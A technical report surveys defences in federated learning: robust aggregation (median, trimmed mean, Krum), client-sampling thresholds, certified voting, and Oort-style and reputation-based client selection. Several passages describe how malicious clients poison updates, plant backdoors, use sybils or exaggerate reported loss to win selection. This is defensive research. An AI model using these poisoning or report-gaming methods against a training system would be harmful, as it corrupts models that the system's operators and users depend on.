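# Client selection and behavioural auditing as defences in federated learning

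## How federated learning works and where dishonest participants can act

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate participants. Each participant, or *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A coordinating computer, the *server*, combines these changes and sends out the updated model. A client may be a phone, a hospital, a company or somebody who owns a few graphics processors. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016), gave the method its name. By 2021, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google was using it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri,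 and the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

The server never sees the clients' data, which makes federated learning attractive but also vulnerable. If a client sends a change that would damage the model, the server cannot inspect the client's dataset to find out why. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), which proposes one defence, the server can check neither where a change came from nor whether it is correct. To defend the model without asking for the data, operators can choose who takes part (*client selection*) and examine what clients send or report for signs that somebody is not following the protocol (*behavioural auditing*).

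### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. In the standard algorithm, federated averaging, the server opens a round by drawing a random fraction of the clients and sending them the current model. Each chosen client k then trains on its own n_k examples by stochastic gradient descent, that is, by many small steps, each of which reduces the error on a handful of examples. It ends up with a slightly different model. The client's *update*, Δ_k, is the difference: its new parameters minus the ones it received. Finally the server adds the weighted mean of the updates to the old model:

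w(t+1) = w(t) + Σ (n_k / n) · Δ_k

Here w(t) is the list of parameters at the start of round t, the sum runs over the clients chosen for that round, and n is the number of examples those clients hold between them. A client with 600 examples therefore counts twice as much as a client with 300. (McMahan and colleagues average the new models and not the differences, which comes to the same thing.)

Letting clients take many steps between averages reduces communication, the scarce resource on phones. Experiments from 2016 used posts by more than 500,000 social network users as a substitute for what people type on their phones. Federated averaging reached 10.5% accuracy at predicting the next word in 35 rounds, while a version with a single step per round took 820. In 2021, plain averaging was still the only combining rule that Shejwalkar and colleagues knew of in deployed applications.

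The 2016 experiments did not include attackers, and McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "never respond or send corrupted updates" among the practical problems beyond the scope of their work. A dishonest client can falsify both Δ_k and n_k in the formula, because the server takes both on trust. The server has to rely on the client for n_k, since only the client can count its own examples. In the 2021 experiments of Shejwalkar and colleagues, a simple cap on the size of the dataset each client may contribute was a highly effective defence against clients that train on corrupted data.

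### What one bad update does to the mean

Ten clients with equal amounts of data might send updates of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 for a single parameter. The mean and the median (the midpoint of the sorted list) are both 4. If the client that sent 2 sends 1,002 instead, the mean rises to 104 but the median stays at 4.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, a single bad client can set the result to any value. Theorists call such a client *Byzantine*, a term from distributed computing for a machine that may behave arbitrarily, whether through malice or malfunction. The remedy is *robust aggregation*, a combining rule that a minority of extreme values cannot control.

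The coordinate-wise median extends the example to the whole model. The server sorts the clients' values for the first parameter and keeps the middle one, then repeats this for every other parameter, of which there may be millions. The resulting update may differ from all those the clients sent.

To compute the trimmed mean, the server again sorts the values for each parameter, but it discards a fixed fraction at each end and averages the rest. Trimming a tenth from each end of the ten numbers removes the 1,002 and one of the 3s, and leaves a mean of 4.375. To set the fraction, the operator has to guess beforehand how many bad clients there might be. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both the trimmed mean and the median.

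Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, treats each update as a whole. With n clients of whom at most f are Byzantine, the server scores every update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and keeps the update with the lowest score. In the example, with f = 1, each update of 4 scores 4 and the update of 1,002 scores almost seven million. The proof requires 2f + 2 < n, so a round of ten clients can contain at most three Byzantine ones.

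Robust aggregation rules can reduce accuracy even when every client is honest. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues compared these rules on an image-recognition task with 1,000 clients whose data differed. The plain mean and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, the median reached 84.2%, and Krum, which discards all but one update, reached 46.9%. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several of the best-scoring updates, reached 86.2%.

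Later theory supports the preference for Multi-Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust. They measure robustness with a coefficient, which is the worst-case squared distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest updates, divided by the variance among those updates. For ten clients, two of them Byzantine, the coefficient by their formulas is at most about 7.8 for Krum and about 4.4 for Multi-Krum with eight updates averaged, and no rule can get below one third.

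The division by the honest variance matters more than the particular numbers because it means the possible damage grows with the variation among honest clients' updates, and these updates vary a good deal in federated learning. This may be partly why practitioners remain unenthusiastic about Krum, the median and related methods. According to *EIFL* (2026), a paper on protecting models from an untrusted server, these methods offer only limited protection against malicious clients.

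### Who may be sending the updates

The proofs for Krum and for the median assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Some clients come close to this because their data resemble the population's. Their updates scatter around a common direction, and no sensible defence will penalise them.

Other honest clients have unusual data. The field calls such differences *heterogeneity*, or non-IID data. A client with examples of only a few of the classes the model must tell apart will push the parameters in a different direction from the rest, which *SpectralKrum* describes as legitimate. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, warned early on that robust methods may mistake these users for noise. The model often works worst for them, so dropping their updates does harm. Heterogeneity also provably limits how well any audit can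 tell them from attackers.

Faults and accidents can also corrupt training data. A bug may invert the pixels of every image before training, a cheap camera may produce blurred pictures, or a user may mislabel an example by accidentally tapping "not relevant". According to the same survey, such failures generally do less damage than attacks but may well be more common. Failures and attacks can look much the same to the server.

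A *free-rider* wants the finished model, or the payment for helping to train it, without doing the work. Lin, Du and Liu first described the problem in *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019), where the client has no data and sends made-up updates to collect the reward. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) covers the harder case of clients that have data and train honestly in the early rounds, then stop, perhaps only now and again, so a good record is weak evidence that such a client is still training.

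A *poisoner* wants to harm the model. It may try to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs, or to plant a *backdoor*, an error that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, a model with a backdoor might label green cars as birds but handle all other pictures correctly. Some poisoners corrupt their training data and otherwise follow the protocol. Others alter the update itself, which gives them at least as much power, because they could directly send any update that bad data could produce.

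*Sybils* are multiple client identities controlled by one participant. They are more a way to amplify dishonest behaviour than a motive for it. A free-rider can use sybils to collect several rewards, and a poisoner can use them to turn a minority into something close to a majority.

The number of dishonest clients a defender should expect depends on whether the attacker has to take over real devices or can invent clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes two camps in earlier research. One assumes that an attacker compromises real devices, which is expensive, and so controls under 1% of clients. The other assumes that the attacker registers invented clients, which is cheap, and so controls more than 10%. Large services such as Gboard and Siri have protections against invented clients, but applications built on third-party software may not.

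Shejwalkar and colleagues had made the same point in 2021. Papers commonly assume that an attacker controls a quarter of the clients, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. At shares they considered realistic, they found much smaller effects than earlier papers had suggested. When 0.1% of clients trained on corrupted data, a model trained by plain averaging lost at most two percentage points of accuracy on each of three benchmarks. When 0.01% of clients altered their updates directly, it lost between 3.7 and 10 points. With a robust aggregation rule, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

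These results concern attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors, and ten points is not negligible. Later work also qualifies the results. In 2024 Mozaffari and colleagues studied an attacker who combines a few compromised devices with many fake ones, and argued that this mixture fits a large share of future applications, such as those on networked cameras and home routers. The 2026 survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, still found that experiments differed so much in their datasets, data splits and attack settings that it was hard to judge which defences would work in practice.

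One phone among a billion is negligible, but in a small federation of ten hospitals, each hospital is a tenth of the clients and takes part in nearly every round. The 2019 survey therefore warned that a single bad client could have an enormous effect in small federations. Shejwalkar and colleagues thought the danger slight, because banks and hospitals sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. That argument is reasonable for banks and hospitals, but it doesn't apply to federations that anyone can join.

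### Where the server can act

The server's first opportunity comes before training, when it decides which clients to invite. *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Gouissem, Chkirbene and Hamila, 2023) describes selecting clients at random, by how much they are likely to improve the model, by computing power and connection speed, and as a security measure. A client that the server does not invite cannot harm that round, but at this stage the server has little information beyond a client's past conduct, its hardware and whatever it reports about itself. Even random selection is limited to the clients available at the time. Phones are usually available only while charging and on wi-fi, and McMahan and colleagues noted that speakers of American and British English will tend to plug in their phones at different times.

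Once the updates arrive, the server can audit them and reject a suspicious update, give it less weight, or record the result in the client's *reputation*, a score that guides selection in later rounds. It can also combine the updates with a robust rule. One such rule is the median, which keeps the middle values without judging individual clients. Krum falls between an audit and a combining rule because the server scores each client's update but discards the scores after the round.

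Auditing requires more than averaging does, starting with server access to individual updates. Secure aggregation blocks this access by using cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. The two conflict enough that *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) lists methods that keep updates encrypted and still resist bad ones as a separate branch of research, alongside robust aggregation and the detection of malicious clients.

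An audit that runs over many rounds also needs persistent client identities, which averaging does not require. McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor, because the algorithm does not need to identify the sender. Persistent identities are also of little help if clients never take part again. If a service has 200 million phones and draws 2,000 of them in each round, about 99% of the phones will not have taken part after 1,000 rounds. An expelled client can also return under another name where new identities can be created freely.

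Last, the auditor needs something to compare an update with. It can use the other updates from the same round if most of them are honest and reasonably alike, or the client's own earlier updates if honest clients behave consistently over time. It can also use a small, clean dataset on the server, which a defence called FLTrust requires, according to *EIFL*. But a server that can obtain such data for every kind of client has less need of federated learning.

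### Two ways for an audit to be wrong

The *false positive rate* is the share of honest clients that an audit flags as malicious. The *false negative rate* is the share of malicious clients that it misses. Neither rate means much alone, because an audit can achieve a false negative rate of zero by flagging every client. Free-riders count as malicious here because they depart from the protocol on purpose. The owner of a faulty device does not, so flagging that device is a false positive, even if excluding its update improves the model.

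The false positive rate is a share of honest clients and the false negative rate is a share of malicious ones, and the two groups may differ greatly in size. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious and that an audit's false positive and false negative rates are both 10%. The audit catches nine of the ten malicious clients but also flags 99 of the 990 honest ones. If the server excludes all 108 flagged clients, more than nine in ten of those it excludes are honest.

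## Random selection and the number of clients to draw each round

A server that selects clients at random never wrongly flags an honest client as malicious, because it doesn't assess their behaviour. If malicious clients are a minority, a large random sample will contain roughly their true share, and a robust aggregation rule can tolerate them. Small samples are less reliable. If one in ten clients is malicious, a server that draws five per round will occasionally draw three malicious ones. They are then the majority in that round and can set the median of the five updates to any value.

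### How chance produces a malicious majority

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) starts with the simplest case, a server that draws one client per round. That client fully controls the round's update, so training is safe only if the server draws an honest client every time. With b malicious clients among n, the probability of drawing only honest clients for T rounds is (1 − b/n)^T. For 500 rounds and 150 clients, this probability is 3.5% if one client is malicious and about one in 10^23 if 15 are.

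For larger samples the count of malicious clients follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the chance that k clients drawn from N, of whom f are malicious, include exactly i malicious ones:

P(i) = C(f, i) · C(N − f, k − i) / C(N, k)

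If the server draws five clients at random from 150, of whom 15 are malicious, the chance of drawing three or more malicious ones is 0.73%. This small risk recurs in every round. If P is the chance of this happening in one round, the chance of it happening at least once in W independent rounds is 1 − (1 − P)^W, which here reaches 97% after 500 rounds.

According to the 2026 thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, a single round in which most of the selected clients are malicious may be enough to ruin the model. Maric and Abbas more cautiously point out that a malicious majority breaks the assumption behind the robustness proofs, but that how much harm follows depends on what the clients send and on the state of the model.

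### How large a sample is large enough

Allouah and colleagues analyse federated averaging with a robust aggregation rule in place of the mean. The server draws n̂ clients per round and sets the rule to tolerate up to b̂ malicious ones, where b̂ is less than half of n̂. The aim is that, with probability at least p, none of the T rounds includes more than b̂ malicious clients.

The chance that one sample contains b̂ or more malicious clients is at most exp(−n̂ · D). Here D stands for D(b̂/n̂, b/n), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the share the rule can tolerate and the true share:

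D(α, β) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β))

The divergence is zero when the two shares are equal and grows as they move apart. Over T rounds the chance of a failure somewhere is at most T times the chance in one round. Requiring T · exp(−n̂ · D) to be no more than 1 − p, and solving for n̂, gives the sampling condition:

n̂ ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(b̂/n̂, b/n)

A server that draws all n clients every round leaves nothing to chance and can ignore the condition. For everybody else it is awkward to use, because n̂ appears on both sides. Allouah and colleagues get round this by setting b̂ just below half of n̂ and allowing for rounding, which produces a threshold that an operator can compute directly:

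n̂ = ⌈ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D(1/2, b/n)⌉ + 2

The half-brackets mean rounding up. For 500 rounds and a 99% chance of success, the numerator is ln(200,000), or about 12.21. If 15 of 150 clients are malicious, D(1/2, 0.1) is about 0.511, the quotient is 23.9 and the threshold is 26. If 30 of the 150 are malicious, the divergence falls to 0.223 and the threshold rises to 57.

Suppose an audit removes 15 of those 30 malicious clients before the server draws. The pool shrinks to 135 clients and the threshold falls to 29. If the audit also removed 24 of the 120 honest clients, a false positive rate of 20%, 15 malicious clients would remain in a pool of 111, and the threshold would be 35.

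| Clients in the pool | Malicious clients | Threshold by the formula | Threshold by exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 (10%) | 26 | 15 |
| 150 | 30 (20%) | 57 | 31 |
| 135 | 15 (11%) | 29 | 17 |
| 111 | 15 (14%) | 35 | 19 |

The figure of 26 appears in the paper. The last three formula thresholds were calculated for this report, as were all the exact counts, which use the hypergeometric distribution. Each exact count is the smallest sample size from which malicious clients stay below half of every sample for 500 rounds with 99% probability. The formula is evidently cautious, giving thresholds nearly twice as large as the exact counts.

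Even a poor audit is therefore useful. One that misses half the malicious clients and expels a fifth of the honest ones still cuts the threshold from 57 to 35. It helps because it expels a larger share of the malicious clients than of the honest ones. If it had expelled half of the honest clients too, the malicious share would still be 20% and the threshold still 57. The same reasoning applies to servers that select clients by their past record. However, the formula uses only the number of clients and does not account for the data lost with the 24 expelled clients.

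The size of the federation affects the threshold only as a ceiling. The number of rounds matters little because it enters through a logarithm, so tripling the rounds to 1,500 raises the threshold from 26 clients to 29. The malicious share matters much more. The formula gives about 600 clients per round at a 40% share and seven at 0.1%, one of the shares Shejwalkar and colleagues tested as realistic for large services. A phone service that draws thousands of clients is therefore unlikely to select too many malicious ones by chance.

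Allouah and colleagues also prove that their threshold cannot be lowered by more than a constant factor without samples failing too often in a large enough federation. But the constant is so large that, with a malicious share of 10% and the numbers above, the proof applies only to samples of one or two clients. The exact counts are therefore a better guide to how much smaller an operator could make the sample.

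### The error that remains

Drawing enough clients prevents a takeover, but the malicious minority still does some damage. Allouah and colleagues measure error by the squared slope of the honest clients' average loss, which is zero where no small change to the parameters would improve the model. Part of this error shrinks as training goes on. With a suitable rule, such as the trimmed mean, the rest is of the order of

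(b̂/n̂) · (σ²/K + ζ²)

and stays however many rounds the server runs. The σ² is the noise that arises because each training step uses only a few examples, K is the number of local steps per round, and ζ² measures heterogeneity. A client that takes more steps averages out some of its own noise, which leaves attackers less to hide behind. More steps do nothing about ζ², which sets a floor under the error whatever the aggregation rule.

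The sample size affects the lasting error through the factor b̂/n̂, which is close to one half at the threshold. For samples of 26, the paper sets b̂ to 11, so the rule guards against a malicious share of 42% when the true share is 10%. In larger samples, the malicious share varies less around the true share, so the server can lower b̂/n̂ and thereby reduce the lasting error.

The improvement tails off, because b̂/n̂ cannot go below b/n. Allouah and colleagues derive a second threshold, beyond which the lasting error is already within a constant factor of the best achievable:

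n̂ = ⌈max{1/(1/2 − b/n)², 3/(b/n)} · ln(4T/(1 − p))⌉ + 2

With a malicious share of 20%, 500 rounds and the same 99%, this comes to 186 clients. In a federation of 1,000, the server can stop at less than a fifth of the clients. A federation of 150 has fewer than 186 clients, so the guarantee requires drawing all of them. Without attackers, drawing more clients usually continues to help, because the leading error term keeps falling as the sample grows.

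### What the experiments found

The 2024 experiments used 150 clients and two image-recognition datasets, FEMNIST (handwritten characters divided by writer) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The server averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, then took a trimmed mean of the results.

One FEMNIST experiment had 30 malicious clients, ran for 500 rounds, and tried sample sizes from 1 to 56 in steps of five. Training failed when the server drew fewer than about 30 clients, which is close to the exact count of 31 and roughly half the 57 that the formula gives. However, whenever a sample contained more malicious clients than the rule could tolerate, the experimenters assumed that those clients had taken control and set every model parameter to zero. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic of sampling but doesn't measure how much harm a malicious majority would do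 in practice.

Allouah and colleagues also trained on both tasks with 15 malicious clients and four kinds of attack. Each round they drew the number of clients their formula prescribes, 26 for FEMNIST and 29 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 training ran for 1,500 rounds. They present the results as confirming the theory. In a separate test, they raised the number of local steps from 5 to 35, and accuracy against the stronger attacks improved, as expected from the σ²/K term.

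### Surviving a bad round

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, object that such samples are too large for a method meant to save communication, and that the 2024 analysis offers no remedy if a sample does contain a malicious majority. In their method, the server stores each client's momentum, a running average of that client's recent gradients (the directions in which its training pushes the parameters). Each round, the server updates the momentum of the clients it has drawn, then applies the robust rule to the stored momentum of all clients. If 20% of the federation is malicious, 20% of the rule's inputs come from malicious clients, whichever clients are drawn. The server also shrinks the stored values a little each round, so that old information gradually loses influence.

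The experiments used 25 clients, five of them malicious. In the CIFAR-10 runs, each client had a 10% chance of taking part in a round, so a typical round had two or three clients. During the first pass through the data, malicious clients outnumbered honest ones in at least one round, and ordinary methods collapsed, even with a robust aggregation rule. The version with memory kept learning and reached the best accuracy in most settings, though it did poorly with some aggregation rules.

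The evidence for the method is mainly experimental. Otsuka and colleagues work through a simplified case in which a tenth of the clients take part, and the proof then holds only if fewer than about 0.2% of clients are malicious, a hundredth of the share in their tests. The server must also store a full-sized vector for every client, and old momentum is a good substitute for new only if the client took part fairly recently. Those conditions suit a few dozen hospitals much better than millions of phones, most of which never take part twice.

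*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* devotes a chapter to another approach, which clips the differences between successive gradients so that even a malicious majority can move the model only a limited distance in one round. Otsuka and colleagues compared their method with a clipping method adapted for deep learning. The clipping method usually survived the bad rounds but ended with lower accuracy than theirs, and when clients' data differed, its results varied widely and it sometimes failed. The version with a proof needs large batches of data at each step, which makes it computationally demanding for neural networks.

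All these calculations assume that every client is equally likely to take part. But the pool of clients available at any moment may differ in composition from the federation. In the formula of Maric and Abbas, if malicious clients are available with probability p_B and honest ones with probability p_H, the expected malicious share of the pool is about

f · p_B / (f · p_B + (N − f) · p_H)

In the earlier example, 15 of the 150 clients are malicious. If they are always available and honest clients are available only a quarter of the time, the malicious share of the available pool is 31%, and the sampling formula gives a draw of 155 clients, more than the federation has. An operator who knows only the share among registered clients would draw 26 and wrongly think that enough. Maric and Abbas recommend that the server postpone a round when too few clients are available, and that it limit the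 weight of any client that takes part much more often than honest clients normally do, which is a simple behavioural audit.

### Voting among models trained on random groups

The methods so far protect a single model. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, instead train many models, each on its own small random group of clients, and classify an input by a vote among them. A malicious client can corrupt only the models of the groups it belongs to, so drawing unusually many malicious clients in one round does not put every model at risk.

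The guarantee follows from counting groups. With n clients, m of them malicious, and groups of k, the share of possible groups without a malicious member is s = C(n − m, k) / C(n, k). In the worst case, every group with a malicious member switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses 1 − s of the vote and the runner-up gains as much, so the result cannot change if the winner's original lead is more than 2(1 − s). With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and groups of ten, s is about 0.816 and the lead must exceed 37 percentage points. This holds for any attack and any training algorithm. Cao and colleagues also prove that no stronger guarantee is possible without assumptions about the algorithm.

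*Certified accuracy* is the share of test examples that the vote classifies correctly and for which the guarantee holds. In a 2021 experiment, 500 models, each trained on ten of 1,000 clients, reached a certified accuracy of 88% on handwritten digits when 20 of the clients were malicious. Ordinary federated averaging is more accurate when no clients are malicious, but its certified accuracy is zero if even one is.

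The guarantee no longer holds once half of the groups contain a malicious client, because attackers could then overturn even a unanimous vote. For groups of two from 30 clients, this happens at nine malicious clients, or 30%, and certified accuracy fell to zero at that point on a task of recognising people's activities from phone sensors. For groups of ten from 1,000 clients, the limit is 67 in theory. In the experiment it was 61, or 6.1%, because the method estimates how all possible groups would vote from only 500 models and has to allow for error. Smaller groups raise the limit, but each model then learns from less data. When only a single model is trained, a larger sample is safer.

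Random groups overlap, so one malicious client can spoil several models. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version with separate groups, in which the server assigns each client to exactly one group by applying a fixed hash function to its user ID. With separate groups, m malicious clients can spoil at most m groups. Each spoiled group can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so a lead of 300 votes withstands 150 malicious clients, or 149 if a tie would go to the runner-up.

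With 1,000 clients split into 500 groups of about two, certified accuracy on handwritten digits was 81% when 100 clients were malicious and the data were evenly spread. With uneven data it was at most 74%. Even if all 500 models vote the same way, the guarantee cannot cover more than 250 malicious clients, a quarter of the total. Harder tasks need more data per model and therefore fewer groups. For CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues divided 100 clients into 20 groups, which caps the guarantee at ten malicious clients.

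The clients do no extra work, because each trains for only one group and small groups need fewer rounds. After training, however, somebody has to store 500 models and run them all for each prediction. The guarantee also depends on the number of malicious identities, not the number of people behind them, so it offers little protection where one party can register hundreds of sybils.

Whether random grouping is good enough depends on how much the clients' data differ. In 2022 Cao and colleagues repeated the assignment 50 times on moderately uneven data and found that the results barely changed. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which different types of client hold entirely different classes, and found that the guarantee depended heavily on which clients were grouped together. Grouping similar clients doesn't solve the problem, because a model trained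 only on the digits 0 and 1 will misread every 2, and no model in the federation learns to tell a 1 from a 2.

Nakada and colleagues therefore have the server ask every client for one short trial update, sort the clients into types by how similar these updates are, and spread each type across all the groups. The vote then withstood nearly twice as many malicious clients as with random grouping. But when groups are assigned by hashing a fixed ID, nothing a client sends can affect the grouping, and this method loses that protection. Its certified accuracy comes from tests with honest clients only, so the guarantee depends on malicious clients not having distorted the sorting.

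## Oort and selection by reported usefulness

Random selection is slow because some of the clients it picks hold only examples that the model already handles well, and others train so slowly that the rest must wait for them. Many published methods therefore favour clients that are fast or have a high *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) describes typical gains. FedCS, which leaves out slow clients, could halve training time. Another method, Power-of-Choice, needed half as many rounds as random selection to reach 60% accuracy at recognising pictures of clothes.

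*Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Cho, Wang and Joshi, 2020) introduces Power-of-Choice. The server draws some candidates at random, sends them the current model and collects each one's loss on its own data. The candidates with the highest losses then train. To save messages, the server can instead use the last loss each client reported. It treats clients it has never chosen as having infinite loss, which ranks them first.

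### How Oort scores a client

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Oort*, combined data and speed in a single score, the client's *utility*:

Util(i) = |B_i| · √( (1/|B_i|) · Σ Loss(k)² ) · (T/t_i)^α

B_i is the client's set of training examples, and |B_i| is the number of examples in it. Loss(k) is the model's loss on example k, so the square root is the root-mean-square loss, an average that gives large losses extra weight. The product of |B_i| and the square root estimates how much the model can still learn from the client. In the last factor, t_i is the time the client takes over a round, T is the preferred length of a round, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. This factor applies only to clients that take longer than T, so a client gains nothing by finishing early.

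In theory the server should favour clients whose examples would change the model's parameters most, but measuring that for every example requires an extra pass through the data. Oort uses the loss instead, because training already computes it and examples with a large loss tend to change the parameters more.

With T at 100 seconds and α at 2, the penalty in the 2021 experiments, three clients might score as follows:

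| Client | Examples | Root-mean-square loss | Time | Utility before the time penalty | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.5 | 80 s | 200 | 200 |
| B | 100 | 3.0 | 200 s | 300 | 75 |
| C | 100 | 1.5 | 50 s | 150 | 150 |

Client B's data is the most useful for training the model, but the client ranks last because it takes twice the preferred time, which cuts its score by three quarters.

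A client reports its loss only when it trains, and the figure goes out of date as the model changes. Lai and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides plays between slot machines that have paid well and machines not yet tried. At the start, Oort gives 90% of the places to untried clients (*exploration*), preferably fast ones, and the rest to clients with high scores (*exploitation*). The exploration share then shrinks by 2% of its value each round until it reaches about 20%, after some 75 rounds. Clients that have not been chosen for a long time get a slowly growing bonus. If the chosen clients' total utility, excluding the time penalty, falls, Oort lengthens T to let slower clients back in.

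In the 2021 experiments, training with Oort reached a target accuracy 1.2 to 14.1 times as fast as with random selection. The gains were smallest in the smallest federation, which had 2,618 clients. In one test on photographs from 14,477 clients, training took 5.8 hours instead of 36.3, and the final accuracy was 64.2% instead of 57.3%. However, Oort distributed the work much less evenly, raising the variance in the number of rounds per client from 0.39 to 6.52. SymbioticLab, which published the code, has since merged Oort into FedScale, a collection of federated learning benchmarks.

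### What a false report can gain

The server can time a client itself, but it has to rely on the client to report its number of examples and its losses. If client C in the table reports twice its real loss, its score rises to 300 and it overtakes client A. Németh and colleagues warn that client selection can help keep attackers out but also creates a new vulnerability, because malicious clients may try to look more appealing.

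Oort's server lacks the data it would need to measure usefulness directly, as Gauntlet does for language models trained by open networks. Privacy protection makes clients' reports even harder to check, because Oort allows clients to add random noise to the loss they report. Lai and colleagues found that Oort still beat random selection when the noise was typically several times larger than the true value. A server that accepts so much noise can hardly treat an inaccurate report as evidence of dishonesty.

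Scores that don't use the loss can have the same weakness. Düsing and Cimiano (2025), in *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies*, draw ten clients at random, then add up to five more whose data would bring the round's mix of classes closest to a target, such as equal numbers of each. On handwritten digits spread very unevenly among clients, this raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.50 to 0.78. But each candidate calculates its own fit, so a client that falsely claimed a good one could keep winning one of the five extra places, though it could not influence the ten random ones.

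Lai and colleagues foresaw that clients might intentionally report an "arbitrarily high training loss" and gave Oort three safeguards:

- It caps each client's utility, for example at the 95th percentile, so an exaggerated report counts for no more than an honest one near the top.
- It draws from a pool of high-scoring clients with probability proportional to their scores, and does not simply take the highest.
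- It stops selecting a client for its score once it has chosen that client more than ten times.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a server runs 500 rounds and draws 100 of 10,000 equally fast clients in each, 80 of them for their scores. A client that exaggerates its loss ties with the top 500 at the cap, so its chance of selection is about 80 in 500, or 16%, against 1% under random selection. After about 70 rounds it has had 11 turns and reaches the limit. Random selection would have given it five turns over the whole run, so the false report still roughly doubles the client's turns, and all of them come early.

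Oort limits how many times a client can be selected, without assessing whether the client is honest. Training usually lowers an honest client's loss, so Oort stops selecting that client before it reaches the limit. Loss stays high for clients with corrupted data and for honest clients whose unusual data the model keeps getting wrong, so the limit removes both.

### Tests with corrupted clients

In their 2021 tests of Oort, Lai and colleagues randomly changed the labels on training photographs, which raises the loss artificially. In one test they changed every label held by some of the clients, and in another they changed a share of every client's labels. Oort outperformed random selection at every level of corruption they tried. However, the corrupted clients reported their losses truthfully, so the tests don't show how Oort performs when a client reports a false loss.

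Later results are less encouraging, even when clients report honestly. Wilhelm, Yilmaz and Kao (2026), in *Noise-aware Client Selection for carbon-efficient Federated Learning via Gradient Norm Thresholding*, added heavy noise to the photographs of six of 30 clients and selected ten clients per round. Oort kept favouring the noisy clients until the limit removed them, and the model's accuracy suffered. The size of the federation probably explains much of the difference. Lai and colleagues relied on having so many clients that any one outlier was unlikely to be chosen, whereas here six noisy clients could fill more than half the places in a round.

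Wilhelm and colleagues add a single test before training begins. Every client reports the size of its gradients instead of its loss, and the server drops clients that report less than half the highest value. With this filter, both Oort and random selection learned faster and ended with higher accuracy. In practice, choosing the cut-off would require a small, representative dataset. Because clients compute their own gradient sizes, the filter can deal with bad data but not with clients that deliberately report false values.

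Oort's safeguards also weaken when training has no fixed rounds and the server fills each place as soon as it becomes free. *Pisces* (2022), which describes a system of this kind, gives the example of a client with a 1% chance of being chosen at each selection. Within five minutes, the client has a 5% chance of being chosen if the server selects once a minute, and a 45% chance if it selects every five seconds. Clients also reach the limit on repeated selection sooner, which can empty the pool late in training.

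*Pisces* replaces the limit with an audit. The server compares the losses of clients that trained on similar versions of the model. It deducts a credit from any client whose loss is an outlier and permanently excludes clients that run out of credits. In a 2022 test on handwritten characters, in which some clients had only wrong labels, the audit improved the final accuracy. As in the Oort tests, the corrupted clients reported their real losses.

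### Cancelling a damaging round

Reported losses can also show the server when a round has gone wrong. Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, describe a scheme, first presented in 2024, that selects clients much as Power-of-Choice does but can also undo a round. In their main experiments, which had 12 clients, a round ran as follows:

1. The server draws nine clients, favouring those with a high reputation, and sends them the current model.
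2. Each of the nine reports the model's loss on its own data, and the server averages the nine figures.
3. If the average is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server discards the current model and goes back to the approved one. Every client that trained in the cancelled round loses 15% of its reputation.
4. Otherwise the server approves the model, and the clients that trained it gain 20%, up to a maximum reputation of 1.
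5. The six clients with the highest losses train next.

Unlike Krum and the median, the scheme works with secure aggregation, because the server never needs to see an individual update. However, this means the server cannot tell which client spoiled a round, so it penalises everyone who trained in it. Honest clients recover after one approved round.

In the 2024 experiments, one of the 12 clients sent harmful updates, either random noise or updates meant to raise the loss. The scheme reached about 80% accuracy in both cases, while plain averaging and Power-of-Choice failed completely. The attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, and no honest client's fell below 0.85. Reputation drops by 15% at a time, so a fall to 0.05 takes at least 18 cancelled rounds, each of which wastes the work of six clients.

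The experiments used a small synthetic dataset. The trimmed mean reached only about 60% accuracy without an attacker but nearly 80% with one. A defence should not do better under attack, so the results may vary considerably from run to run.

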